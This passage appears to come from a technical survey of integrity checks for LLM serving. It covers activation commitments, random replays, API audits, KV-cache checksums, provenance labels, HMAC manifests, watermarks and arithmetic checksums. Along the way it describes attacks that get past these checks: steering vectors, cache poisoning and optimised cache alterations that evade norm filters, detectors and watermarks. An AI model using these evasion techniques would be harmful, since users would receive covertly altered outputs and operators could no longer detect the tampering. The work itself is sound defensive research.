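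Baser and colleagues designed a check that a customer can do without a GPU. The server represents its activations as a polynomial in several variables and publishes a short commitment to it. The customer asks for particular values, and the server returns them with proofs that they belong to the committed polynomial. The customer then recomputes each value from its inputs and the model's weights. For Llama 2 13B, the method added 0.97% to the running time on the server's side and 0.12% on the customer's. It detected 96% of the attacks in the test where TOPLOC detected 83%.

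The chance of detecting an alteration in one layer is at least about

p [1 − (1 − ρ)^k]

where p is the chance that the customer checks that layer, ρ the share of its values that are wrong, and k the number of values checked. A steering vector that changes every value makes ρ equal to 1, so one value from the right layer is enough. If a flipped bit changes one value out of 4,096, checking 100 values in the right layer finds it only 2.4% of the time. The commitment also doesn't establish where the activations came from, so an intruder can commit to a clean run that had nothing to do with the reply.

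Zero-knowledge proofs can cover every operation while keeping the weights secret, but they are far too slow. Karvonen and colleagues cite zkLLM, which needs 986 seconds to prepare a commitment and 803 seconds to prove a single step of a 13-billion-parameter model. If both were repeated for every token, a 2,000-token reply would take about 41 days.

### How many requests to check

Suppose an intruder alters 1% of requests, and the operator replays 300 chosen at random. If each replay is a perfect check, the chance of missing every altered request is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. This chance barely depends on the total number of requests, as long as the total is much larger than 300. For an alteration rate of 0.1%, Cankaya calculates that 3,200 checks give a 96% chance of finding at least one altered request. With a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, those checks would take about a hundred-thousandth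 of the computing power used for OpenRouter's daily traffic.

Real checks are less reliable. If a replay detects only half of the altered requests, the chance of missing all of them rises to 0.995³⁰⁰, or 22%. A 1% false-alarm rate would also produce about three false alarms among the 300 requests, which is also the expected number of altered requests.

Random checks are much less useful against an attack on one person. If an intruder alters a single conversation out of a million, 300 random checks have a 0.03% chance of including it. An operator who wants to protect a particular medical or financial conversation has to replay that conversation. The operator also has to keep secret which requests will be checked, or the intruder will avoid tampering with those.

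### What a customer can test

Most customers see only the text, but if the model's weights are public, they can check that text against their own copy of the model. The easiest test is to set the temperature to zero, so that the service should always choose the most probable token, and replay the text through the copy to check each choice. Karvonen and colleagues tried this on several companies that serve Llama 3.1 8B. The test can reveal honest mistakes, but a dishonest provider could pass it by running the correct model only for requests at temperature zero.

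*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs no seed or special temperature. For each prompt, the customer gets one reply from the service and many, typically 100, from their own copy of the model. They score every reply by how highly its tokens ranked in their copy's predictions, then sort the replies by score. If the two models are the same, the service's reply is equally likely to land anywhere in the order. If the service's replies cluster at one end over many prompts, that indicates the models differ.

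The researchers tested quantised models, harmful fine-tuning, complete replacements and hidden system prompts that weakened the model's refusals. They didn't test steering, but the test might detect a permanent steering vector because that also changes which replies are likely. The test needs many prompts, so it can't detect a single altered conversation.

Customers can't rerun a model's computation if its weights are secret. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares a service's one-token answers with those from a deployment that the customer trusts, such as the developer's own service. An audit uses at most a few hundred output tokens. The comparison could expose a reseller that has altered the model, but the answers will match if the developer's service has the same alteration.

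Differences occur in practice. Karvonen and colleagues cite an evaluation by Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, in which the tool use of some companies serving the model was only a 61% to 72% match with the reference version's. But a difference doesn't prove tampering. At temperature zero, Wimbauer and colleagues could perfectly identify the serving program, attention program and GPU type from a model's replies to as few as 113 prompts, so an honest provider's answers can change measurably when it switches to a different type of GPU.

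## Can stored and transmitted caches be authenticated?

A replay repeats the computation that the KV cache is meant to avoid, so an operator can't run one every time a server reuses a cache. A faster check is to hash the keys and values when the server stores them, hash them again before each use, and compare the two hashes. Storing and copying data involves no rounding, so this check needs no tolerance ε and detects even a single-bit change. It can't detect a state that was already wrong when the server first hashed it.

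### What a cache label covers

vLLM computes its cache block hashes from the tokens and uses them only to find the blocks, so the hashes can't authenticate the blocks' contents. A match shows only that the server once stored a block under that hash.

The correct state is F(W, x_1, …, x_t), a function of the model's weights W and the tokens x, but the label mainly covers the tokens. The label can therefore match even if the stored numbers have changed, the server used different weights, or two different texts share a label.

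Shared labels are the easiest of these problems to prevent. The predictable hashes that vLLM disclosed in February 2025 came from Python's built-in hash function, which isn't designed to resist attackers. MITRE's *vLLM using built-in hash() from Python 3.12 leads to predictable hash collisions* (2025) rates the flaw's severity at 2.6 out of 10, partly because an attack would be complex. A post on vLLM's forum, *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, proposed switching to SHA-256, a cryptographic hash. Nobody knows how to find two inputs that have the same SHA-256 hash. With SHA-256, hashing 50,000 tokens took 3.64 milliseconds instead of 0.83.

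vLLM's labels also cover the text before each block, since the same tokens produce different keys and values after different text, as in the attack by Zhu and colleagues. Some systems leave out the earlier text so that they can reuse a passage wherever it appears. *HijackKV* (2026) describes how an attacker could exploit this by sending a passage that other users are likely to need, preceded by text of the attacker's own. The system stores the passage's keys and values, which still carry the influence of the attacker's text, and serves them to others.

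### One flipped bit in a shared block

Yamamoto and Matsuura (2026), in *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems*, tested how corrupting a stored cache affects a model's replies. They ran Qwen3-8B on vLLM with a system prompt of about 103 tokens, whose cache blocks all requests shared. In each corruption trial, they used software to flip one bit of one cached value. The model always chose the most probable token, and in 60 control trials without a flip, every reply matched its baseline exactly, so any difference in the corruption trials came from the flip.

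The experiment had 2,400 trials, 150 for each of the 16 bits in a bfloat16 number. At 13 of the 16 positions, the flips changed some replies but almost always left them coherent. In one reply, a suggested label for a picture of an atom changed from "Helium" to "Oxygen". Flips in the three highest exponent bits caused almost all of the 176 cases of repetitive nonsense, and the highest bit alone caused 127.

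Flipping the lowest bit changes a number by less than 1%, but it changed about 20% of the replies. Many of these changes were probably harmless, since only about a tenth of the tokens differed on average. A replay with a realistic tolerance might miss this flip, but a hash of the stored values would detect it.

The damage didn't spread to requests with a different system prompt, whose replies were unchanged in all 120 trials. It also didn't fade over time. The researchers sent 100 further requests after each of 240 flips on Qwen3-8B and a second model. The share of altered replies stayed constant, and the server never removed a damaged block. If a flip alters half the replies, a block that serves 10,000 requests produces about 5,000 altered ones. An operator who watches overall quality may not notice, because most of these replies look normal and other users' replies are unaffected.

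### Checking a block and replacing it

Yamamoto and Matsuura added a checksum to vLLM in about 100 lines of code:

1. When a shared block is full, the server computes a SHA-256 hash of its keys and values in all layers.
2. Each time a request needs the block, the server computes the hash again.
3. If the two hashes differ, the server evicts the block (removes it from the cache) and recomputes it from the tokens.

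In a test, the checksum detected all 120 bit flips and raised no false alarms in 3,000 requests without flips. Recomputing the block requires one pass over the affected text. Rounding may make the new block differ from the original in its last bits, but this causes no false alarm because the server gives the new block its own hash.

A bit that flips after the check but before the GPU reads the block can still affect one batch of requests, and so can a flip in a new block that the server hasn't hashed yet. The researchers suggest computing the hash on the GPU to narrow both gaps.

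The speed test showed no slowdown, but it ran one request at a time on a computer whose processor and GPU share memory. An ordinary server would have to copy each block from the GPU to the main processor for hashing. A block of 16 tokens takes up 2.25 MiB in Qwen3-8B, so reusing 10,000 tokens would mean copying and hashing about 1.4 GiB.

In April 2026 the researchers reported the weakness to vLLM's maintainers with a patch, but the maintainers declined the patch because they considered the attack implausible in current deployments. Nobody had flipped a chosen bit in a long-lived shared block on real hardware, and the study doesn't either. But accidental memory errors can have the same effect, and the checksum would detect those too.

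An ordinary hash also gives weak protection against an intruder who can write to the server's memory, because they can change the block and replace its hash. Preventing this requires a secret key that the intruder doesn't have. In *When Shuffling Fails*, Yi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) propose VeilKV, which protects stored caches with authenticated encryption. This hides the data and adds a short tag that only a key holder can compute, so decryption fails if anyone has changed the data. They developed VeilKV after showing that some other schemes, which disguise a cache by secretly rotating and shuffling its numbers, don't reliably hide the text.

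### Reading the wrong block

A checksum doesn't help when the server reads an undamaged block that belongs to another request, as in the BlockJack attack. Ordinary programming errors can cause the same fault. *KVGUARD* (Cheong, Kim and colleagues, 2026) collected 29 bugs in how vLLM and SGLang handle cache blocks, taken from the two projects' patch histories. In one bug, two requests shared a block containing "It is", and a scheduling error made one of them write its next word, "job", over "is". Later requests that reused the block then read "job" where their own text had "is".

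Standard tools for finding memory errors miss these bugs. The server reserves one large region of GPU memory and divides it into blocks itself, so every address in the region looks valid to these tools.

KVGuard keeps a small shadow record for each block. The record lists which requests may read or write the block, and which of its entries the server has filled since it last assigned the block. KVGuard uses these records at five points:

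- when the server assigns, shares or frees a block
- when it builds the table of blocks for each request
- when it copies that table to the GPU
- when a GPU program looks up a block in the table
- when the program reads or writes an entry

In the "job" example, the second request has permission only to read the shared block, so the last check stops the write.

KVGuard caught all 29 known bugs and found eight new ones, three in vLLM and five in SGLang, without any false alarms. Most of the known bugs had no visible effect when the researchers reproduced them, but one of the others made requests access other requests' blocks 276 times in a single run, and 30 of the 64 replies changed.

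With all checks on, Qwen 2.5 14B took 3.0% longer per token on vLLM and 7.4% longer on SGLang. A 1-billion-parameter model took up to 3.7 times as long on ordinary conversations and up to 10.8 times as long on long prompts, because the checks took at least as long as the model's own work. The records use at most 0.11% as much memory as the cache. Cheong and colleagues recommend using the tool to test new software and investigate incidents, or running it on a small sample of live requests.

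KVGuard's permission check should also catch a BlockJack attack, because the altered table entry points to a block that the request has no permission to read. But Cheong and colleagues tested KVGuard against programming errors, not Rowhammer, and an attacker might be able to flip bits in the shadow records too. KVGuard also doesn't check the keys and values themselves, so it would miss a flipped bit in a correctly assigned block.

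### Same text, different weights

The many servers in a large service can share a store of caches. *Preserving Provenance in Shared KV Caches for LLM Serving* (Song, Cao et al., 2026) examines three programs that connect vLLM to such stores. All three label caches by their tokens and a few details of the model. The labels omit the version and precision of the weights, any adapter (a small set of extra weights that specialises a model for a task), and the salt that keeps groups of users apart.

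A server can therefore load a cache that different weights produced. The researchers tested this on vLLM and SGLang by filling the store under one configuration and reading it under another:

| What differed | Effect on the second server |
|---|---|
| Adapter | Accuracy at classifying short reviews fell from 94% to 64% |
| Version of the weights | Accuracy fell by 14 percentage points with a 0.5-billion-parameter model, but by a statistically insignificant 1 point with a 32-billion one |
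| Precision of the weights | Wording often changed, but accuracy didn't fall significantly |
| Number format of the cache | Accuracy on reasoning questions fell from 94% to zero |

The adapters and versions in these tests were trained to give opposite labels, positive or negative, to the same review. Ordinary updates should do less harm. A standard model still scored 94% when it used caches from an earlier stage of its own training.

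The store returns exactly the data it received, so a checksum passes even though the state isn't what the intended weights would compute from the text. This mismatch involves no attacker or memory error.

Song and colleagues propose a rule that they call the provenance contract. For the same tokens x and two configurations c₁ and c₂,

KV(x, c₁) ≠ KV(x, c₂) ⇒ Key(x, c₁) ≠ Key(x, c₂)

KV is the computed cache and Key is its label. Two labels must differ if their configurations produce different caches or if the operator doesn't allow the two requests to share a cache. The researchers implemented this by adding a hash of the adapter, salt, weight version, precision and cache format to the label.

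Each of these needs an identifier that is the same on every server and changes when the data changes. A file name isn't enough, because an operator can replace an adapter's weights and keep the name. The researchers therefore hash the adapter's contents on SGLang, but on vLLM they use its name, which doesn't protect against this.

The new labels eliminated all the mismatches in the tests. One test simulated a server that starts up during a model update, when the store still holds caches from the old version. With the old labels, all 100 requests received outdated caches and accuracy was 73%, compared with 92% with the new labels.

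The extra time per request was at most 0.34 milliseconds, less than the normal variation between runs. The larger overhead is storage, since each configuration needs its own copy. Twelve prompts took up 214 MB under one configuration and 856 MB under four. When the copies no longer fit in a fixed amount of memory, the server handled 15 requests per second instead of 42.

The researchers also wrote a program that looks for settings that affect a cache but are missing from its label. It keeps the text fixed, changes one setting, and reports a fault if the cache changes but the label doesn't. It tests only the settings it is given, so it can miss others that cause a mismatch.

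### Caches passed between agents

Agents that exchange caches instead of messages need to check data from another machine. Luís Brito and Carlos Baquero compared several ways to do this in *When Latent Agents Lie*. In their system, a planner lists the evidence needed to answer a question. Each of several specialists reads the question and part of the evidence, then sends a coordinator a short written statement and its entire cache. A verifier can reject a specialist after reading its statement, but it can't read the cache. The coordinator combines what it receives to answer the question.

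All agents ran on Qwen3-4B. The main test had 65 questions for which no specialist held all the evidence. The coordinator answered 33.8% correctly with the caches and 23.1% with only the written statements. That difference could be due to chance, but on 7,405 questions from another benchmark the figures were 45.0% and 24.4%. The caches carry useful information, though they averaged 279 MB per question.

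The researchers then altered one specialist's cache but left its written statement unchanged. Replacing part of the cache with random numbers, or multiplying that part by eight, reduced accuracy from 32.3% to zero. Reversing its sign did no harm, so the coordinator tolerates some large changes. Filtering by the written statements raised accuracy only to about 15%, because a specialist with a corrupted cache could still have a plausible statement.

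A second filter measured the size of the numbers in each specialist's keys and rejected any specialist whose result was more than 1.25 times the typical size for the others. It caught every case of both harmful attacks, rejected no honest specialists and restored accuracy to 33.8% and 38.5%.

But an attacker can alter a cache while keeping its size normal. When the researchers optimised the altered cache to cause wrong answers without making it larger, accuracy fell to 7.7% and the filter caught none of the 65 cases. A trained detector also caught none once the researchers adapted the attack to evade it, and it gave worse results than dropping specialists at random. These attacks needed full access to the model and a separate optimisation for each question. Alterations prepared without that access did much less damage.

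### A manifest with a secret key

Brito and Baquero had more success with a manifest, a short record that travels with each cache. It lists the specialist, the session, the model, a hash of the written statement, the shape of the data and a SHA-256 hash of the keys and values. The sender computes

tag = HMAC(k, manifest)

where k is a secret key and HMAC is a standard method for combining a key with a hash. The coordinator computes the tag from the cache it has received and rejects the cache if the tags differ. An attacker who changes the cache in transit can't compute a new tag without k. One who substitutes a genuine cache from another session also fails, because the session is part of the manifest.

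The coordinator accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. HMAC practically guarantees this result if the program is correct, so the test mainly checks the program. The test was also indirect, because the researchers hadn't kept the full caches from their earlier attacks and tested the manifests on stored descriptions of them instead. In separate tests on actual keys and values, a cache with a single changed number was rejected.

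After a rejection, the coordinator can drop the specialist or use only its written statement. Dropping the specialist gave an accuracy of 33.8% on the main test, compared with 18.5% for using the statement. On 100 questions from the second benchmark, where an optimised attack had reduced accuracy from 47% to 16%, the two methods did about equally well, at 45% and 46%. Dropping a specialist also loses its evidence, so it works only if the other specialists have enough information to answer.

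The sender and the coordinator share the HMAC key, so either of them could have produced the manifest's tag. HMAC is therefore not a digital signature, though people often call such a manifest signed. With a digital signature, only the sender holds the private key, so an outside auditor can check who sent the cache.

If a single hash covers the whole cache, the coordinator has to read the whole cache to check it, which is slow when it needs only a small part. Baser and colleagues describe a standard alternative, the Merkle tree. The sender hashes each block, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats this until one hash remains. To check a single block, the receiver needs one neighbouring hash from each level. A text of 128,000 tokens has 8,000 blocks of 16 tokens, so the receiver needs 13 neighbouring hashes to check one block.

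### A watermark inside the cache

The manifest can't expose a compromised specialist that computes a harmful cache and tags it with its own key. Marjan Beheshti and Ronghua Xu designed *KVMARK* partly to address this problem. The sender hides a weak pattern in the attention keys and values themselves, and a verifier who knows the secret key checks whether the pattern is still there.

The key determines which 16 of the 128 numbers in each key or value vector carry the pattern, and a sign (+1 or −1) for each of them at every position. The sender adds a small amount α times the sign:

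Ṽ = V + ασ

Here V is an original number, σ is its sign, and Ṽ is the number the sender transmits. The signs average to about zero, so the pattern is hard to find without the key. In nine statistical tests, an outsider's 16 best guesses included at most 3 of the marked dimensions on average, compared with 2 by chance.

To look for the pattern, the verifier multiplies each number by its expected sign, averages over the attention heads and calculates

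c = Σ vᵢ / (√n ‖v‖)

where v is the list of n results. If the original numbers are 0.9, 0.5, −0.4 and −0.8, the signs are +, −, − and +, and α is 0.3, the sender transmits 1.2, 0.2, −0.7 and −0.5. Multiplying by the signs gives 1.2, −0.2, 0.7 and −0.5, which add up to 1.2, so c is 1.2 / (2 × 1.49) = 0.40. For the original numbers, the sum and the score are zero. KVMark averages the scores over all layers, and over keys and values, and accepts a cache if the result is above 0.01.

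Beheshti and Xu tested this on four agents that solved 500 school mathematics problems, passing on a cache three times per problem. Across these 1,500 handoffs, the score was at least 0.291 with the right key and at most 0.007 with a wrong one. The agents solved 92.4% of the problems with the watermark and 92.0% without it. The test shows that KVMark reliably detects its own pattern, but not that altering a cache removes the pattern.

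In fact, harmful changes often left most of it intact. The researchers altered marked caches with random noise and with the DiffMean attack on cache handoffs:

| Change to the marked cache | Average score | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 92.4% |
| Compression to 8 bits | 0.296 | 93.0% |
| DiffMean, strength 2 | 0.302 | 1.4% |
| DiffMean, strength 4 | 0.287 | 1.0% |
| Noise in the values, strength 0.5 | 0.291 | 0.0% |
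| Noise in keys and values, strength 4 | 0.036 | 1.0% |

*KVMARK* reports 100% detection for all of these attacks, meaning that the score stayed above 0.01. Under the paper's own rule, the verifier accepts a cache with such a score, so it would have accepted all these damaged caches.

A higher threshold wouldn't solve the problem. DiffMean at strength 2 ruins the answers but lowers the score by only 0.005, which is less than the standard deviation of 0.009 across honest handoffs. If honest scores follow a bell curve, a threshold of 0.303 would reject about a third of them. It would also reject most caches compressed to 8 bits, which work as well as the originals.

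The claim that KVMark can identify the altered layers needs a similar qualification. When the researchers added noise to the values in 17 of 36 layers, the score fell in all 17 and did not change in the other 19. In layer 24, for example, it fell from 0.363 to 0.329. But they measured these drops by comparing each altered cache with a clean copy of itself, averaged over 500 cases. A verifier with a clean copy could find the altered layers by subtracting one cache from the other. Without one, it would need to know the normal score for each layer, and the researchers didn't test how well that works for a single cache.

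### Binding the watermark to a question

KVMark does work well against replayed caches if its key depends on the question. With a fixed key, an attacker could record a marked cache and replay it for a different question, and all 500 caches replayed this way passed. Beheshti and Xu then added a hash of the question to the key, which gives each question its own pattern, and only 1 of 500 passed. Secret signals protect sensors against replayed readings in a similar way. The hash doesn't cover the cached keys and values, so it doesn't prevent changes to a cache that stays with its own question.

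The watermark can also expose an agent in the middle that discards its input and makes up a new cache. Honest agents add to the cache without changing earlier entries, so the first agent's pattern should still be there at the end. A made-up cache lacks the earlier patterns. The first agent's pattern was present in all 500 normal runs, but in only 3 of 500 runs in which the second agent ignored its input. However, an agent that keeps its input and adds misleading entries passes the check, because it can mark them with its own key.

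Compressing the cache to 16 or 8 bits doesn't cause false alarms at the threshold of 0.01, but removing tokens from it does, because the signs depend on each token's position. If a server drops the third token, every later entry moves up one place and no longer matches its expected sign. Sliding windows, which discard the oldest tokens, cause the same problem.

Adding the watermark took 224 milliseconds and checking it took 154 for a text of 14 tokens. Both times grow in proportion to the text's length, so with the current program a text of 1,400 tokens would take about 22 seconds to watermark and 15 to check. Beheshti and Xu expect to make this much faster by generating the signs on the GPU. An operator who uses KVMark would also have to treat the watermark as part of F, or a replay would report it as an alteration.

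### What a passed check proves

| Check | What it shows if the cache passes | What can still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | The data matches the stored hash | The state was wrong before hashing, or an intruder replaced both |
| KVGuard | The request may use this block, and the server has filled it | The keys and values |
| Provenance label | The block's label matches the tokens and the listed settings | The keys and values, or a setting missing from the label |
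| Manifest with a secret key | A key holder sent exactly this data for this session | The sender's computation |
| KVMark | The cache carries the right pattern for this sender and question | Harmful changes that leave the pattern in place, or the sender's computation |

None of these checks shows that the keys and values were computed correctly from the text. If an intruder adds a steering vector while a server processes a shared system prompt, the server will store the altered keys and values, hash them and attach a valid tag. The intruder can then remove the vector, and every later check will pass for as long as the server keeps the block. If a bit flips in that block, the server will evict and recompute it, which removes the tampering unless the vector is still active.

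An operator could close this gap by having a trusted computer replay the text before issuing a tag. For a system prompt shared by 10,000 requests, this adds only one extra pass over the prompt. The server could also store the trusted computer's copy of the cache, which removes the need to check whether two copies match within a tolerance. If a cache serves only one conversation, the extra pass can't be spread over many requests. For Brito and Baquero's specialists, the trusted computer would also need to see each specialist's private evidence.

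## Can errors be caught inside the arithmetic?

The chip can also make a mistake while computing the keys and values, before the server hashes them. Silent data corruption occurs when hardware returns a wrong result without signalling an error. The cause may be a manufacturing defect, ageing or radiation. Error-correcting memory doesn't prevent these mistakes, because they happen in the circuits that calculate.

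Such errors are rare on any one chip, but large systems use thousands of chips. Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions in 54 days of Llama 3 training to silent data corruption, and Google estimated one such event every week or two while training Gemini (both cited in Ma, Pei and colleagues, 2025, *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*).

### Where a wrong number does the most harm

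Most numerical errors don't change a model's answer. In *Not All Errors Are Equal*, Huang, Di and Li (2026) flipped one bit per run in three models of 3.8 to 8.5 billion parameters, in either a freshly computed activation or a stored weight. Across 13 tasks, average accuracy never fell by more than about five percentage points.

The timing of the error mattered most. In multiple-choice tests the first generated token is usually the answer, so an error in computing that token did the most damage. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, such errors lowered average accuracy from 83.7% to 79.5%, while errors in later steps had no effect. Longer answers were also more vulnerable at some steps than others. In one mathematics problem, errors at most steps left the answer correct, but errors at two steps made it wrong up to 10% of the time.

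Errors in the last three or four layers did more harm than earlier ones, because fewer layers remained to dampen them, but the difference was only one or two percentage points in Microsoft's Phi model. The harm depended more on which operation within the last layer had the error. Errors in the MLP's down-projection, which compresses a long vector back to the width of the residual stream, did the most harm, reducing Phi's BoolQ accuracy from 84.0% to 76.8%. Errors in the projection that expands the vector did the least. Huang and colleagues suggest that expansion spreads an error over many numbers, while compression concentrates it.

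The models used float16, a 16-bit format in which flipping the highest exponent bit typically multiplies or divides a number by 65,536. Flipping that bit cut Phi's accuracy on BoolQ to 62.8%, while flipping any other bit left it above 80%. Flips in the KV cache lowered average accuracy by less than one point, but the effect varied by layer. On another test, Phi scored 82.5% with flips in layer 8 of the cache and 73.3% with flips in layer 9.

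### A checksum for matrix multiplication

Nearly all of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication. In 1984 Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham published a way to check a multiplication without repeating it, called algorithm-based fault tolerance. If C = AB, each entry of C is

C_ij = Σ_k A_ik B_kj

Adding up the entries in column j gives

Σ_i C_ij = Σ_k (Σ_i A_ik) B_kj

The left side is a column sum of C, and the bracket on the right is a column sum of A. Multiplying the column sums of A by B must therefore give the column sums of C.

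Suppose A has the rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), and B has the rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The correct product has the rows (19, 22) and (43, 50). The column sums of A are 4 and 6, and multiplying them by B gives 4 × 5 + 6 × 7 = 62 and 4 × 6 + 6 × 8 = 72. If a flipped bit turns the 50 into 58, the second column of the product adds up to 80 instead of 72.

The column sums show that the error is in the second column. The row sums show which row it is in because, by the same reasoning, the row sums of C must equal A multiplied by the row sums of B (11 and 15).

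| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Actual row sum | Expected row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 19 | 22 | 41 | 41 |
| Row 2 | 43 | 58 | 101 | 93 |
| Actual column sum | 62 | 80 | | |
| Expected column sum | 62 | 72 | | |

Both differences are 8, so subtracting 8 from the entry in row 2, column 2 repairs it. *ATTNChecker* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2024) can find the row from column sums alone. It calculates a second set of column sums in which each entry is multiplied by its row number. In the example, the second column gives 22 + 2 × 58 = 138 instead of 122. Dividing this difference of 16 by the original difference of 8 gives the row number, 2.

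In control engineering terms, this is a parity relation, a combination of known quantities that must equal zero. It holds for any A and B, so it needs no model of normal behaviour and no separate calibration for different kinds of text, such as recipes and legal contracts.

Multiplying two n-by-n matrices A and B takes n³ steps, while multiplying the column sums of A by B takes n². When a model generates a single reply token by token, A has only one row, so its column sums are A itself and multiplying them by B repeats the whole multiplication. Row sums still take little compute, because B holds the weights and the program can add up each of its rows in advance.

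An operator can also check only some of the multiplications. Huang and colleagues protected those that shorten a vector or keep its length. This prevented 80% to 90% of the accuracy loss from the errors they injected, while covering only about 31% of the multiplication work.

### How rounding sets the threshold

The chip rounds the actual and expected sums along different paths, so the check needs a threshold. Ma and colleagues use a standard rule that raises an alarm if

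‖Cw − A(Bw)‖ > k u ‖A‖ ‖B‖

Here w is a column of ones, so Cw holds the row sums of C. Each entry of C is a sum of k products, and u is the largest relative error from a single rounding. For a matrix, ‖ ‖ is the largest row sum of absolute values, and for a column it is the largest absolute value.

With k = 4,096, the factor ku is about 0.00024 for 32-bit numbers but 16 for bfloat16. No correct row sum can be larger than ‖A‖‖B‖, so a bfloat16 threshold sixteen times that size would miss almost every error. The rule assumes that every rounding error is as large as possible and has the same sign. V-ABFT, a 2026 method, estimates the likely rounding error from the mean, minimum and maximum of each row, which gives a tighter threshold.

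### Checksums for attention

The column-sum method doesn't work for softmax, the step in attention that turns scores into proportions. Softmax replaces each score s with eˢ and divides by the total. The exponential of a sum isn't the sum of the exponentials, so the column sums of the proportions can't be calculated from the column sums of the scores.

Liang and colleagues work around softmax by dividing attention into three sections: computing the scores, mixing the values, and the final projection. They calculate new checksums after softmax, so an error in softmax goes unnoticed. This gap is small because multiplications make up more than 99% of the computation in attention.

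ATTNChecker targets infinities, undefined results and extremely large numbers, which can ruin a training run. An ordinary checksum can detect an infinity but can't locate it, because that would require dividing infinity by infinity, which is undefined. ATTNChecker instead searches the affected row or column for the extreme value and rebuilds the correct value from the others. It detected and corrected every injected error of this kind in four small language models and lengthened training by 7% on average.

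Titopoulos, Alexandridis and Dimitrakopoulos (2025), in *Custom Algorithm-based Fault Tolerance for Attention Layers in Transformers*, use a single check called Flash-ABFT. For one query, attention mixes the value vectors v_k in proportions p_k. If sum(v) means the total of a vector's entries, then

sum(Σ_k p_k v_k) = Σ_k p_k sum(v_k)

The chip adds to each value vector an extra entry equal to the sum of the others, and processes it the same way. Suppose the vectors are (2, 4) and (6, −2), with sums 6 and 4, and are mixed in proportions 0.75 and 0.25. The output is (3, 2.5), which adds up to 5.5. The extra entry is 0.75 × 6 + 0.25 × 4, also 5.5.

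The researchers simulated a chip running attention layers from four models and flipped one random bit in each of 10,000 runs per setting. They report that the check detected between 96.94% and 98.87% of the flips. Another 0.6% to 2.7% hit the checking circuit and raised an alarm although the output was correct. They chose the threshold of 10⁻⁶ by experiment for these layers.

The detection rates are hard to reconcile with the paper's equations. The output and the check use the same proportions, so a wrong score affects both equally. If a fault swapped the two proportions in the example, the output would be (5, −0.5), which adds up to 4.5, and the extra entry would also be 4.5, so the check would pass. Some of the flips hit the registers that hold the queries, and a wrong query produces wrong scores. ATTNChecker should catch a miscalculated score because it checks the scores separately.

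### Checking only the size of the numbers

A cheaper check tests whether a result is larger than it could possibly be. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, an entry of C can't exceed the length of its row of A times the length of its column of B:

|C_ij| ≤ ‖a_i‖ ‖b_j‖

To save memory, a program can use the lengths of the longest row and longest column to set one limit for every entry. In the 2 by 2 example these lengths are 5 and 10, so the limit is 50, and the wrong entry of 58 exceeds it. If the same error of 8 turned the 22 into 30, the size check would miss it, but a checksum would catch it.

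Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026) compared this check with V-ABFT in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*. They flipped between 1 and 256 bits in the outputs of linear layers, which multiply their inputs by weights. In four models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters, the size check retained 99% of V-ABFT's detection capability, and neither method raised a false alarm. But V-ABFT also missed many errors in the lower bits, so the 99% may only mean that its thresholds were about as loose as the size limits.

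The size check did much worse on the router, the part of a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to a few of its specialised sub-networks. It retained only 55% of V-ABFT's capability there. A small error can change the router's choice without making any number unusually large.

*FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) records the smallest and largest activations in selected layers while the model generates the first token, and uses them as limits. It doubles these limits, then clips any later value outside them. In tests on seven models, this reduced wrong answers caused by bit flips by 92.92% on average and added 3.42% to the running time.

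FT2 has no limits to apply while the model generates the first token, the step that Huang and colleagues found most fragile. Sun and colleagues consider errors there negligible because the step is short and the first word is often unimportant, such as "the". That assumption is reasonable for their open-ended questions, but not for a multiple-choice test whose first token is the answer.

| Method | Injected errors | Result | Added cost |
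|---|---|---|---|
| Flash-ABFT (Titopoulos and colleagues) | One flipped bit in a simulated attention chip | 96.94% to 98.87% of flips detected | 5.3% more chip area, under 1.9% more energy |
| ATTNChecker (Liang and colleagues) | One infinite, undefined or huge value during training | All detected and corrected | 7% of training time |
| FT2 (Sun and colleagues) | One or two flipped bits in a linear layer | 92.92% fewer wrong answers | 3.42% of running time |
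| Cauchy-Schwarz limits (Altenbernd and colleagues) | 1 to 256 flipped bits in a linear layer | 99% of V-ABFT's detection capability, or 55% for the router | Under 5% of running time, against 6% to 13% for checksums |

These results can't be used to rank the three methods because the tests differed. FT2's figure counts wrong answers, so missing a harmless bit flip doesn't affect it, whereas Flash-ABFT's figure counts flips whether or not they would have changed an answer. ATTNChecker was tested only on extreme values, which are the easiest to detect.

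### Checksums on faulty machines

Checksums did poorly on hardware with real faults. Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that a cloud provider had withdrawn for producing silent errors. They trained a model on these machines using 32-bit numbers, with checksums on every linear layer. The checksums raised frequent alarms on one machine and few or none on the others.

The errors may have been too small to exceed the threshold. In an earlier test, one machine got about 0.5% of its attention outputs wrong, at worst by a factor of about 1,100. The researchers estimate that even these errors would change a row sum only about fivefold, which the threshold would probably allow. The checks also reduced the load on the chips, and these machines made fewer errors under a lighter load. The errors may also have occurred outside the matrix multiplications. The compiler bug in Anthropic's postmortem,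 for example, affected the selection of the most probable tokens, which no multiplication checksum covers.

Ma and colleagues conclude that recomputation may be the most reliable way to detect such errors. *SpareTrain*, by Park, Kim and colleagues, executes every operation twice during training and reduces the overhead to between 3% and 14% by using idle GPU time and recomputation that the training program already does to save memory. If both runs use the same chip, an error that repeats exactly will go unnoticed.

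### Correct arithmetic on altered numbers

A checksum tests whether the chip correctly multiplied the numbers it received. Suppose an intruder changes the first row of A from (1, 2) to (2, 2) before the multiplication. The product now has the rows (24, 28) and (43, 50), with column sums 67 and 78. The program multiplies the column sums of the altered A, 5 and 6, by B and also gets 67 and 78, so the check misses the change. It also misses a steering vector added to the residual stream between two operations, for the same reason.

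A cache that someone alters before attention reads it also passes the arithmetic check. Titopoulos and colleagues assume that a separate mechanism protects the stored queries, keys and values. An arithmetic error below the detection threshold can enter the cache and affect later tokens. When Altenbernd and colleagues turned off the cache and recomputed the keys and values at every step, fewer of their injected errors changed the output.

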